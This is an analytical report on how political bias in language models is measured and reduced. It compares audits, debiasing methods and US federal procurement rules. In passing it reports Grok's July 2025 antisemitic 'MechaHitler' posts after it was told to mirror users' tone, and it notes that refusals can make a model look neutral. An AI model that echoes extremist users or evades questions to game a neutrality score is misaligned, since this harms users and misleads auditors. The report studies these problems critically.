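Ratings by the same person are also related. Each reader made about 18 ratings, and a reader who sees left-wing slant everywhere will skew all of them. Because each reader's ratings are spread over many models, such readers mostly shift all the models in the same direction. The ranking of the models is therefore more reliable than the finding that a particular model is left of neutral. A single Gemini model classified all of the Swedish texts, so any tilt it has affects every score.

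The 66 models on Smartvote are not independent data points, because they come from 27 families and versions of the same model usually share much of their training. The Swiss audit repeated its analysis with one average per family and reached the same conclusions. But different families may also be related, since developers sometimes train a model on another model's output. The Decoder suggests this as a possible reason for Grok's left-leaning answers.

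In the referendum test, all eight models moved in the same direction between the questionnaire and the referendums. The paper's p-value of 0.008 is the probability of this happening by chance, 2 × (1/2)⁸. But all eight voted on the same 48 proposals, and if those proposals happened to suit the centre parties, the models would all have moved together. The p-value therefore supports a claim about these 48 votes much more than one about concrete policies in general.

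### Why can verdicts on one model differ?

The results for Grok can all be correct. The Post found that Grok 4.3 gave more right-wing answers than the other five models but still gave left-wing answers more often than right-wing ones, so it was right-wing only relative to the other models. Its spread across issues also seems wide. In the Post's test, it gave only right-wing arguments on transgender rights, which matches its conservative texts on gender in Swedish. An audit with more questions on gender and migration would place it further right than one with more questions on taxes and healthcare.

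The remaining differences may come from the model version and the response format. Readers rated a Grok model from 2025, while the no votes came from Grok 4.20, which had to choose between yes and no. A tendency to reject proposals would affect yes-or-no votes much more than essays.

How OpenAI's models compare with others depends heavily on the task. The Post found GPT-5.5 the most one-sided of six models, while Bruinsma and colleagues found that OpenAI's model wrote balanced texts more often than the other five. The Post asked about American politics and limited answers to 30 words, whereas the Swedish tasks used by Bruinsma and colleagues mostly left room for both sides. The Post's result is more relevant to a voter who wants a one-line answer, and the Swedish result to a student who wants an essay.

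The next table shows which quantities each design can identify. "Partly" means the audit collects relevant data but mixes the quantity with something else or covers only one form of it. For example, the referendum tests cover changes of language but not paraphrases, and asking each questionnaire item only once mixes issue spread with noise. Naming the party behind a motion doesn't test user accommodation, because it tells the model nothing about the user. The Swedish study sent each prompt without earlier conversation, and the planned next step is to test the effect of a user's chat history.

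| Audit | Lean | Issue spread | Wording instability | Run-to-run variation | User accommodation | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss questionnaire | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |
| Swiss referendums | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Parliamentary votes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Swedish texts | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Readers' ratings | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |
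| Washington Post | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |
| Anthropic, published scores | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| OpenAI, published scores | No | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |

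## Does reducing lean make a model less predictable?

In principle, debiasing could make a model less predictable. Suppose a model must answer every item with either a left-wing option (−1) or a right-wing one (+1), and picks the left-wing option 90% of the time. Its lean is −0.8. Its total variance is 0.36, because on two-option items the variance always equals 1 minus the square of the lean. If a developer gets the model to pick each side half the time, the lean shrinks to 0 and the variance rises to 1.

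As the second section explained, this rise doesn't make the model less predictable if it is all issue spread. Whether it is depends on how the developer removes the lean. Completely reversing some answers adds issue spread, while pushing every answer towards 50% adds erratic variance.

A language model gives each possible answer an internal score. The gap between two scores sets the log-odds, which is the logarithm of one answer's probability divided by the other's. Suppose one wording raises the log-odds of the left-wing answer by 0.5 and another lowers them by 0.5:

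| | Before debiasing (90% left) | After debiasing (50% left) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a left-wing answer, first wording | 93.7% | 62.2% |
| Chance of a left-wing answer, second wording | 84.5% | 37.8% |
| Variance between wordings | 0.008 | 0.060 |
| Answers at temperature zero | Left both times | Left, then right |

Wording affects the internal scores equally in both columns, but it causes about seven times as much variance after debiasing. A developer who removes lean by shifting all the scores equally should therefore expect forced choices to vary more with wording, unless the method also makes the model less sensitive to it.

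### What does a neutral answer cost?

The trade-off is avoidable if the model can give a neutral answer, scored 0. If it does so for a share q of its answers and its lean is L, then:

total variance = 1 − q − L²

| | Left | Neutral | Right | Lean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before debiasing | 90% | 0% | 10% | −0.8 | 0.36 |
| Debiased, no neutral answers | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| Debiased, often neutral | 18% | 64% | 18% | 0 | 0.36 |
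| Debiased, nearly always neutral | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0 | 0.10 |

This model would have to give neutral answers at least 64% of the time to lose its lean without a rise in variance. Refusals have the same effect as neutral answers if the auditor scores them as 0. If the auditor discards them, the variance of the remaining answers is 1 in each of the last three rows.

Neutral answers have no downside on a questionnaire, but a chatbot user has usually asked for something. A refusal gives that user no help. A balanced essay is much better for someone who wants to understand an issue, but it takes longer to read and doesn't help someone who asked for a campaign speech.

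### Telling the model to be neutral

The easiest way to debias a model is to add an instruction. Debevc and colleagues tested models on the Political Compass both without a political role and with an instruction to answer as centrists. The table shows the economic results for the four largest models. A strong answer is "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree". Random answers would point left 50% of the time.

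| Model | Strong answers, no role | Strong answers, centrist | Pointing left, no role | Pointing left, centrist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 52% | 19% | 61% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61% | 21% | 71% | 64% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 74% | 53% | 65% | 65% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 67% | 41% | 67% | 64% |

The instruction mostly made the answers milder without changing which side they were on. In the largest Gemma model, about 11.5 of the 18 economic answers leaned left, compared with 12.8 before. The share of its social answers that leaned left barely changed (71%, compared with 70% before), but the share of strong answers fell from 57% to 26%.

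The drop from 71% to 64% removes a third of the excess over the chance level of 50%. We can roughly estimate the effect on the score by placing the four answers at −1, −1/3, +1/3 and +1 and assuming that strong answers are equally common on both sides. The largest Gemma's economic lean then shrinks from −0.31 to −0.13, and the total variance of its answers falls from 0.56 to 0.28. Lean and variance fall together because the model can move to milder answers on the scale.

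This calculation can't separate issue spread from erratic variance. The model may give milder answers but switch sides more often when the wording changes. Debevc and colleagues tested 300 prompt combinations with and without the centrist role, so they have the data to check this. They plot the individual results for both conditions but don't give a number for how much the centrist scores vary between prompts.

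Their results for other roles suggest that more extreme positions can be more stable. When they told the 12-billion-parameter Gemma to answer as a Marxist, its average economic score moved from −2.73 to −7.42, and the standard deviation between prompts was only about 0.49. Part of this stability probably comes from the limits of the scale (see the second section). Moving a model back towards the centre could increase its instability for the same reason.

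In a separate task, Debevc and colleagues asked the models whether 30 debate topics expressed a positive or negative view of their subject. The centrist role reduced accuracy by 2.6 percentage points on average, while roles to the left or right of center reduced it by about 9 to 12 points.

Phan and colleagues found a larger loss when they gave Claude Opus 4.7 the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses on its website. The model's score for treating opposing sides alike rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but its helpfulness score fell from 64.3% to 52.4%, mainly because fully helpful answers became only partly helpful. These scores are averages, so they don't measure spread. Users might not notice the loss, since readers in the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall rated answers written under a neutral instruction as higher in quality.

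### Training for equal treatment

In May 2026, Phan and colleagues, most of them at the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, published Political Consistency Training, a method that rewards balance and helpfulness together. "Consistency" here means treating two political sides alike, so a model can score well on it and still change its answers when the wording changes.

Their test uses 50 pairs of subjects, such as Islam and Christianity or California and Texas. The model receives the same request about both, for example to argue that each one is bad. Five forms of request and four adjectives (good, bad, right and wrong) make 1,000 pairs of answers. GPT-5.5 then grades them in two ways:

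- **Sentiment Consistency:** the grader reads both answers together and looks for 38 ways of slanting a text, such as using loaded words about one side or hedging only the facts that help it. It finds no bias, slight bias or frequent bias.
- **Helpfulness Consistency:** the grader reads each answer separately and rates it unhelpful, partly helpful or helpful.

The second score averages helpfulness across the two sides. A model that fully helps one side and refuses the other would get 50%, and so would a model that half-helps both. This matters less at high scores. With a score of 95%, the two sides' averages can be at most 10 percentage points apart.

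Either score alone would be easy to game. A model would do well on the first by hedging about everything, which treats both sides alike, and on the second by writing one-sided praise or criticism on request.

The training therefore uses two sets of about 500 prompts. Prompts in the first set ask how good or bad something is, and the reward depends only on helpfulness, from −4 for a refusal to +2 for a thoughtful, direct answer. Prompts in the second set simply say "Tell me about" a topic. For each topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro writes a subtly left-wing answer and a subtly right-wing one as reference points. It then places the model's answer on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right), with 3 as the balanced midpoint, and also rates its helpfulness. The reward is the product of two numbers:

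| Answer | Balance | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced and helpful | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Slightly slanted but helpful | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Balanced but evasive | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly slanted but helpful | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Balanced but broken | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying the two means that balance can't make up for a useless answer. The reward also applies to each answer separately. Suppose half of a model's helpful answers are strongly left-wing and the other half are strongly right-wing. Its average position is 3, so a reward based on the average would be the same as for a perfectly balanced model. Under this scheme, it earns 3 per answer, compared with 12 for a model that is balanced every time. The training therefore discourages erratic answers as well as a steady lean, at least on this kind of prompt.

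Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model. Its Sentiment Consistency rose from 20.9% to 61.5% and its Helpfulness Consistency from 51.6% to 95.1%. The best of the other models in the main comparison, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4% and 87.6%. On Anthropic's paired prompts, which differ considerably from the training prompts, even-handedness rose from 82% to 98% and refusals fell from 4% to 0%, so the gain in balance didn't come from refusing more.

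The model is still far from balanced. If slight bias earns half marks, a score of 61.5% means that the grader found some bias in 39% to 77% of the pairs. Other graders were stricter, and DeepSeek V4 Pro gave the trained model only 45.2%. The meaning of "balanced" also depends on Gemini's reference answers. If its left-wing examples are more strongly slanted than its right-wing ones, the model will learn an off-centre midpoint.

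The training also reduced the model's lean on forced choices between two American policy proposals, from −8.1 to −5.0 on a scale that places Bernie Sanders at −11.4 and Donald Trump at +9.7. The two-option arithmetic applies to these items, but Phan and colleagues don't report whether the choices became less stable.

They do publish how much the scores vary between the five forms of request, which is close to a measure of instability. The standard deviation fell from 7.4 to 5.7 points for Sentiment Consistency and from 13.6 to 1.8 for Helpfulness Consistency. With only five forms, the first change could easily be chance. The second is very large, although a score of 95% has less room to vary than one of 52%. On a fixed scale, the maximum possible standard deviation at those scores fell by a little over half, but the actual one fell by almost nine-tenths, so the reduced room to vary probably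 doesn't explain all of the improvement.

This is encouraging, but the five forms aren't paraphrases. "Argue that Texas is bad" and "Tell me evidence that supports that Texas is bad" are different requests. The figures also compare averages over many answers, which can stay the same while individual answers change. They show that the model treats different requests more alike, but not whether it gives the same answer twice.

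The training also made the model's choices weigh people's lives more equally. The test asks the model to choose between outcomes affecting different numbers of people from different groups, and its choices imply an exchange rate between their lives. For groups with different political views, the typical exchange rate with moderates fell from a factor of about 28 to about 5, and the spread between the groups halved. This is closer to a fall in issue spread than in erratic variance, because it concerns differences between groups rather than between repeated answers.

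### Can opposite slants in training data cancel out?

A developer might try to remove lean by training on equal amounts of left-wing and right-wing text. An experiment in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) suggests this can go wrong, although the researchers designed it to test something else. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write answers to 3,240 pairs of political prompts, each with a strongly progressive, moderately progressive, moderately conservative or strongly conservative slant. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the answers.

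The model's score on Anthropic's even-handedness test fell from 82.0% before this training to 49.8% after it. If the four slants were about equally common, the training data had almost no lean on average, yet the model learned to treat the two sides much less equally. This fits the reasoning behind Phan and colleagues' reward, which scores each answer separately so that opposite slants can't cancel out.

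Harris and colleagues tested whether a model can learn good behaviour from such flawed data. They labelled each training prompt with the slant of its answer. After training, they used the label "UNBIASED", which had never appeared in the training prompts. Even-handedness reached 64.8%, compared with 49.4% when they trained with shuffled labels that no longer matched the answers. The share of refusals was 0.005, down from 0.038 with ordinary training on the same data, and their measure of unequal hedging fell from 1.67 to 1.31.

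The labels therefore restored less than half of the even-handedness lost to the biased data. The untrained model was still more even-handed, though it also refused more often (0.087). The grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, is closely related to the model that wrote the training answers, so Harris and colleagues take the results to indicate only the direction of the effect.

They repeated the training with five random seeds. This shows how much the outcome differs between training runs, but they didn't measure how much a single model's answers vary before and after training. The method also deliberately makes the model depend on a label in its prompt that names a slant. In their tests, the labelled model followed the named slant more closely than the shuffled one did. A company that used such a model without the label might get a very different slant.

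### Steering a model's internal activity

Researchers can also change the numbers that a model computes while it reads and writes, which are known as activations. This is called steering, and it usually works as follows:

1. Researchers give the model statements from opposing political sides and record its activations.
2. They find the direction in which the two sets of activations differ most clearly.
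3. While the model writes an answer, they add or subtract a multiple of that direction.

Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Towards Fairness*, used this method on a Mistral model and a DeepSeek model. In Urdu, Mistral's economic score moved from 2.5 to 0.0 and DeepSeek's from −1.0 to 0.0. DeepSeek's social score moved from −1.23 to +0.2, slightly past neutral. In a separate test of steering strength, the best setting cut social bias by about half, and stronger steering cut it by less. Nadeem and colleagues warn that too much steering may over-correct or destabilise a model's outputs, but they do not report how much the answers varied before and after steering.

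The bias measure for that test counts politically loaded keywords, such as "equality" and "traditional", and compares the totals for each side. An answer with no keywords scores zero. The quality score deducts points for answers that are very short, very long, repetitive or ungrammatical. An empty answer such as "This is a complex question on which thoughtful people hold many different views" would count as perfectly unbiased and get full marks for quality, so the test doesn't distinguish empty answers from useful, balanced ones.

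*Bias Beyond Borders* extends the method to more than 30 languages. It first aligns the political directions found in different languages, so that the same correction works in each, and then steers less strongly when the model is uncertain. It publishes the average stance in 32 languages before and after steering, and these averages can be used to calculate the spread:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
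| Average over all languages | −0.13 | −0.04 |
| Standard deviation between languages | 1.17 | 0.40 |
| Portuguese | −2.49 | −0.78 |
| Zulu | +2.62 | +0.90 |

This is the clearest fall in wording instability in any of these studies, since the language of a question should not change the answer. An auditor who reported only the average over all languages would almost miss it, because opposite leans in different languages had already cancelled out.

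However, steering shrank the stance in every language by a similar proportion, leaving between 31% and 44% of the original. Making every answer vaguer would have the same effect, and the scores suggest this may have happened. A classifier labels each answer, and the score is its confidence multiplied by 5 for a mild stance or 10 for a strong one. The published intervals for English imply that the typical size of a score fell from about 4.2 to 2.2. A mild answer labelled with full confidence would score 5, so after steering the classifier's confidence was typically below 50%.

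That could reflect thoughtful answers that weigh both sides or muddled ones. The study's automatic quality checks can't distinguish between them, because they measure only length, coherence and vocabulary. The study also uses Political Compass statements both to build its steering directions and to test the model, so the effect on other questions may be smaller. It doesn't report how answers vary between paraphrases or repeated runs.

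In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B the Political Compass test with 11 phrasings of the instruction, but they steered the model towards one side instead of the centre. They did this by adjusting a quarter of its attention heads, the components that pass information between words. In English, the scores moved in the intended direction under all 11 phrasings.

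The side effects depended on the language and direction. The table shows the average number of the 62 statements that got an unusable answer at a medium steering strength:

| Language | No steering | Towards conservative | Towards liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |

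In Turkish, steering towards liberal answers left only about 29 usable answers. An auditor who compared the scores before and after steering would be comparing two quite different tests. Moving a model to the centre may need weaker steering and make fewer answers unusable, but the table shows why a new lean score is hard to interpret without the number of unusable answers. In their main results, Gurgurov and colleagues report how much that number varies between phrasings, but not how much the political scores before and after steering vary.

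### Grok in July 2025

Grok is the best-known case of a chatbot failing after a company tried to change its political tone. In June 2025 Elon Musk, who owns its developer, xAI, complained that Grok was repeating the views of the traditional media. On 6 July xAI added a line to Grok's published instructions telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. Two days later, as NPR and the Guardian reported, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

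xAI apologised on 12 July. It blamed an update to the code that supplied Grok's instructions on X, which had been active for 16 hours, and said that the underlying language model was not at fault. The update told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. According to xAI, this made Grok follow earlier posts in a conversation even when they were extremist.

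If that is right, the model failed largely because it accommodated users, not because it varied erratically. The instructions xAI blamed also differed from the published line about political correctness, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. Telling a model to be blunt is also different from telling it to be balanced. The case is therefore weak evidence that reducing lean in general makes models unpredictable.

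It is much better evidence that an average can miss a serious problem. Suppose a change moves one answer in 1,000 from 0 to +1. The lean and the variance each rise by only 0.001. An audit with 500 prompts would have a 61% chance of finding no extreme answers, and it would need about 3,000 prompts for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Nobody has published such a comparison for Grok before and after the update. News reports can't substitute for one, because they concentrate on the worst posts and don't show how many ordinary replies Grok wrote in the same hours.

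### A test that could answer the question

These studies show that debiasing doesn't always increase every kind of spread, but none of them reports how erratic variance changed on the same items. An auditor could measure it by putting identical prompts to a model before and after debiasing:

1. The auditor chooses 50 items and writes ten wordings of each. People from both political sides check that all ten mean the same thing.
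2. The original model answers each wording five times, at its normal temperature and without any information about the user. That gives 2,500 answers.
3. The debiased model answers exactly the same prompts, with the same settings.
4. If the debiasing is an instruction, the auditor also tests an unrelated instruction of similar length, such as one about formatting. Any extra text might change the answers, and this shows how much of the change has nothing to do with politics.

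The auditor should run the test once with fixed options, including a neutral one, and once with written answers. Raters who don't know which version of the model wrote an answer should score its position and its helpfulness separately. This would catch empty answers that pass an automatic quality check.

The results need separate columns, because different changes can produce the same lean. In this invented example, refusals count as 0 for lean, erratic variance and extremity:

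| Version | Lean | Erratic variance | Extremity | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.30 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 2% |
| Debiased, milder answers | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 2% |
| Debiased, unstable answers | −0.05 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 2% |
| Debiased, frequent refusals | −0.05 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 40% |

An audit that reported only lean would rate the three debiased versions equally good. The first is a real improvement, the second has the trade-off described at the start of this section, and the third looks the most stable only because it so often declines to answer. The auditor should also divide the erratic variance into wording instability and run-to-run variation, since lowering the temperature can turn run-to-run variation into wording instability.

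This design is large enough to detect moderate changes. If the answers are roughly normally distributed, then with 50 items and ten wordings, the 95% interval for the ratio of the two versions' wording variances would run from about 17% below the estimate to 20% above it. The fourfold rise in the third row would be easy to detect.

If extreme replies occur once in 1,000 answers, the 2,500 answers would also have a 92% chance of including at least one. But ordinary questions might never trigger a failure like Grok's, which xAI said depended on what other people had already posted. The auditor would need a second set of prompts that place the same questions in hostile or extremist conversations, and should report those results separately.

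## How do governments use neutrality evaluations?

The United States requires language models sold to the federal government to be politically neutral, but it has not decided how to measure neutrality. The requirement comes from Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025. According to Mondaq's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, the order directs agencies to buy only models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to be accurate and admit uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids a model from manipulating its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". It also forbids the developer from intentionally building in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

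No audit can test whether a developer intended a model's lean. Model E from the first section always answers −0.2, and it would give the same answers whether its developer wanted that lean or had just trained it on text that leaned left.

### What agencies must ask for

The order gave the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 120 days to explain how agencies should apply the principles. OMB took 141 days and issued memo M-26-04 on 11 December 2025. Under OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), agencies have to:

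- write compliance with the principles into every new contract for a language model, and into existing contracts where practicable;
- ask the vendor for its acceptable use policy, its guidance for users and a document describing the model, its risks and its test scores;
- ask the vendor for a way to send feedback on outputs that violate the principles, and give their own staff a process for reporting such outputs.

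If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract.

Evidence from bias tests is optional, but an agency that wants more assurance may ask for the methods and results of the vendor's own bias evaluations. OMB gives the example of "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics", which is how Anthropic's test works. The agency may also ask for a comparison of the model's scores on ambiguous and straightforward questions and, in some cases, for results in several languages.

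The memo sets no metric, passing score, or rule on repeated testing, so a vendor could satisfy an agency's request by running each prompt pair once and reporting a single average. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

Some of this flexibility is sensible. OMB notes that neutrality matters less than accuracy for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, and a reseller may know little about how a model was trained. But without a common metric, two agencies can reach opposite conclusions from the same answers.

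The Energy Department's instructions to its contracting officers, dated 8 May 2026, are more specific. Under *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a model must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint in its default behavior". Contractors must test for systematic bias, using prompt pairs and ambiguous questions where feasible, and check every year that the model still complies. If a contractor fails to fix a problem, the department can withhold payment.

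The word "systematically" means that Model B could pass. It answers +0.8 or −0.8 depending on how a question is worded, so it doesn't systematically favour either side, even though all its answers are far from neutral. Model C takes strong but opposite positions on different issues, and should fail because the clause protects individual viewpoints as well as parties. Model D mirrors each user's politics. The clause allows a slant when the user makes an "explicit request for a particular perspective", so whether D passes depends on whether telling a model your politics counts as such a request.

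The department doesn't specify how many prompts or wordings the tests need. It also describes the test questions as both "Contractor provided" and "Government-defined", so it is unclear who chooses them.

### The contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that agencies across the government use, so its terms apply more widely than a single department's. In March 2026 it published a first draft of an AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), followed by a revised draft on 17 June. Two law firms compare the drafts in Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) and Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) describes the final version.

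| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to ensure neutrality and truthfulness | Ensure neutrality and truthfulness | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective |
| Ban on building in partisan judgments | Yes | Yes | No |
| Government's own tests | Allowed, with no duty to disclose them | Allowed, with disclosure if GSA acts against the contractor | Allowed, for "bias", "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors |
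| Suspending the model | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Contractor's liability for decommissioning costs | No cap | Capped, after notice and a chance to fix the problem | Capped at 25% of the order |

The March draft also named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of an ideological dogma, and GSA dropped that in June.

The final clause is a class deviation, which means contracting officers can use it before GSA completes formal rulemaking. GSA set 19 October 2026 as the clause's effective date. It stays in place until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a regulation, which would involve another round of public comments. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, GSA also planned to add it on 6 November to the Multiple Award Schedule, a large set of standing contracts.

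GSA has therefore removed most of the neutrality standard but kept the right to test for bias. Contractors must still provide documents and testing methods tied to the "unbiased AI principles" on request, although the clause no longer lists those principles. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, says in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) that the changes show how unworkable the requirement is. GSA could not drop it completely because the executive order still applies.

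It is also unclear what the remaining tests should count. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), supports evaluating models for bias but told Will that she doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. The most natural reading is that the tests should measure the share of answers that contain an opinion the user didn't ask for, which would be unsigned.

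### When a test and a complaints channel disagree

Suppose an agency is choosing between two models, X and Y. Their scores follow normal distributions on the usual scale from −1 to +1 (ignoring the few scores from Y that would fall outside that range). X has a lean of +0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Y has a lean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

| | Model X | Model Y | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
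| Lean | +0.1 | 0 | Y |
| Average distance from neutral | 0.12 | 0.40 | X |
| Answers more than 0.2 from neutral | 16% | 69% | X |
| Answers more than 0.6 from neutral | About 3 in 10 million | 23% | X |

For Y, a score of 0.6 is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 standard deviations from the average, and 11.5% of a normal distribution lies beyond that point on each side. For X, the nearer limit is (0.6 − 0.1)/0.1 = 5 standard deviations from its average.

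If the agency compares average lean, it buys Y. It also buys Y if it tests whether each model's lean differs significantly from zero. With 500 independent answers, X's lean is 22 standard errors from zero, while Y's usually won't differ significantly from zero. X fails partly because its answers are so consistent that the test detects even a small lean.

Now suppose the agency tries both models and waits for complaints. In 10,000 political answers from each model, Y gives about 2,300 that are more than 0.6 from neutral, and X almost certainly gives none. If one in 100 people who receive such an answer reports it, the agency gets about 23 complaints about Y and none about X, and would conclude that Y is the biased model. OMB's memo provides for both kinds of evidence but doesn't explain what to do when they conflict.

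Complaints aren't a reliable measure either. They don't reveal X's consistent lean to the right, because 84% of its answers are right of neutral but no single answer looks bad enough to report. They also depend on who complains. If users report 2% of Y's strongly left-wing answers but only 0.5% of its strongly right-wing ones, the agency will receive about 23 complaints of left-wing bias and six of right-wing bias, even though Y has no lean.

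X's small tilt would add up if an agency used it to draft a million public letters, so X isn't the better choice for every purpose.

### Objections from both directions

Some critics think the rules are too weak. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Hickok's (2026) main objection is that vendors evaluate their own products. An earlier OMB memo on buying AI calls for independent evaluation, but M-26-04 doesn't mention it.

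Hickok also objects that complaints go to the vendor, which has an interest in dismissing them. This is only partly right, because agencies must also set up a reporting process for their own staff. But the memo doesn't require one for members of the public who use a government chatbot.

OMB's guidance also leaves a gap for existing contracts, which it asks agencies to amend only where practicable. xAI signed an 18-month contract in September 2025 to supply Grok to federal agencies. A coalition that included Hickok's organisation warned OMB that Grok violates the executive order, citing the model's claims about "white genocide" in South Africa and its repetition of Holocaust denial arguments. The government kept expanding its use of Grok, although Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, had told a Senate subcommittee that the penalties for selling the government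 an untruthful model were "pretty harsh".

Those examples are serious, but they don't show how often Grok gives such answers in government use. OMB hasn't said how many violations would put a vendor in breach, so neither the coalition nor xAI can cite a threshold that would settle the dispute.

Other critics fear that the rules give officials too much power. The privacy group EPIC (2026) joined the Center for Democracy & Technology, EFF and Upturn in asking GSA to remove the neutrality requirement from the June draft. They called it technically infeasible, poorly defined and open to political misuse. If nobody defines neutrality in advance, an administration can fail a model it dislikes, and developers may change their models to avoid that.

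Companies had a more practical version of this worry. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small software firms, objected that a contractor could work hard to comply and still lose its contract because an agency interpreted the principles differently. It cited the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as evidence that such decisions can be arbitrary. It also pointed out that every developer deliberately selects training data, so a ban on embedding ideological judgments through data selection could apply to almost any model.

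The Business Software Alliance (2026) asked GSA to use widely available evaluation methods instead of undisclosed ones. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that a coalition of contractors wrote that companies cannot "guarantee model neutrality" if they don't control the underlying model. GSA's move to "reasonable efforts" addresses much of the coalition's objection, but it doesn't address the objection to undisclosed tests, since the final clause lets the government test for any "other factors" it chooses.

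The government's basic argument for the rule is reasonable. Its agencies serve people of all parties, and OMB wants their models to be reliable and free from "harmful ideological biases or social agendas". The Energy Department adds that neutrality helps maintain public trust in government. There is also a good reason to keep the exact questions secret: companies that know them can build models to pass, as the Association for Competitive Technology acknowledges.

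Schools deal with the same problem by publishing the syllabus and marking scheme but not the exam questions. GSA could publish its neutral point, scoring method, pass marks and some sample questions, and keep the real questions secret. The association asked for something close to this when it requested that contractors get a fixed general description of the benchmarks when they sign. Publishing the method would also limit political misuse, because officials could not change the standard after seeing a model's answers.

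The free speech objection is stronger when the government regulates AI than when it buys it, because a company can turn down a GSA contract but can't opt out of consumer law. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, invited comments on a policy statement about the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems, the subject of EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026). According to Free Press' *FTC's Artificial Intelligence 'Policy Statement' Is Latest White House Effort* (2026), a press release opposing the proposal, the FTC would treat AI outputs that the administration considers "ideologically motivated" as deceptive. EFF (2026) argues in a joint comment that this would violate the First Amendment by making the commission a judge of what AI systems may say.

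### Which statistic suits which use?

An agency procuring a model needs limits on both lean and extreme answers. It should also require the vendor to show that the lean is small, because a test that only checks for a statistically significant lean is easiest to pass with few prompts and noisy answers. For example, the agency could require the whole 95% interval for lean to lie between −0.15 and +0.15, and allow no more than 1% of answers to be more than 0.6 from neutral.

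With 500 independent answers, X's interval for lean runs from about 0.09 to 0.11 and it has no extreme answers, so it passes. Y also passes on lean, with an interval of about ±0.04, but clearly fails on extreme answers. If Y's vendor ran only 20 prompts, the interval would widen to ±0.22 and Y would fail on lean too. It takes about 300 answers, none of them extreme, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of a model's answers are extreme. The exact limits are a political choice, but the agency can announce them before it sees any results.

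The agency also needs a limit on how often the model refuses to answer, and it should test the model with the same instructions and settings its staff will use. It should repeat questions in different wordings to find out why a model like Y varies so much. If the answers change erratically with the wording, the vendor has to make the model more consistent, but if the model takes strong, stable positions on particular issues, the vendor has to correct them one by one.

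Average lean is more useful for tracking versions of one model, because the disputed neutral point doesn't affect the comparison. If an auditor places neutral 0.1 too far left, both versions score 0.1 too far right, and the difference between them is still correct.

Using the same prompts for both versions also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose answers to 500 prompts have a standard deviation of 0.5 in each version, and the correlation between the two versions' answers is 0.8. The standard error of the change in lean is then 0.014, compared with 0.032 if each version gets a different set of 500 prompts.

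GSA's final clause requires contractors to report within seven days any material change that materially increases "output bias". If a contractor replaced X with Y, the average lean would fall from 0.1 to 0, but the share of extreme answers would rise from almost none to 23%. A contractor that measured bias only by average lean would have nothing to report, so contractors should also compare the spread, the extreme answers and the refusals.

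**Election warnings.** The Dutch data protection authority tested chatbots' voting advice to warn voters rather than to choose a supplier. For a warning, the most useful statistic is how often chatbots match each party's voters to that party, with the worst result reported separately. Suppose 15 parties have equal numbers of voters, and a chatbot is right for 96% of voters from 14 of them but never recommends the fifteenth. Its overall accuracy is about 90%, so reporting only that figure would conceal its failure for all of the fifteenth party's voters.

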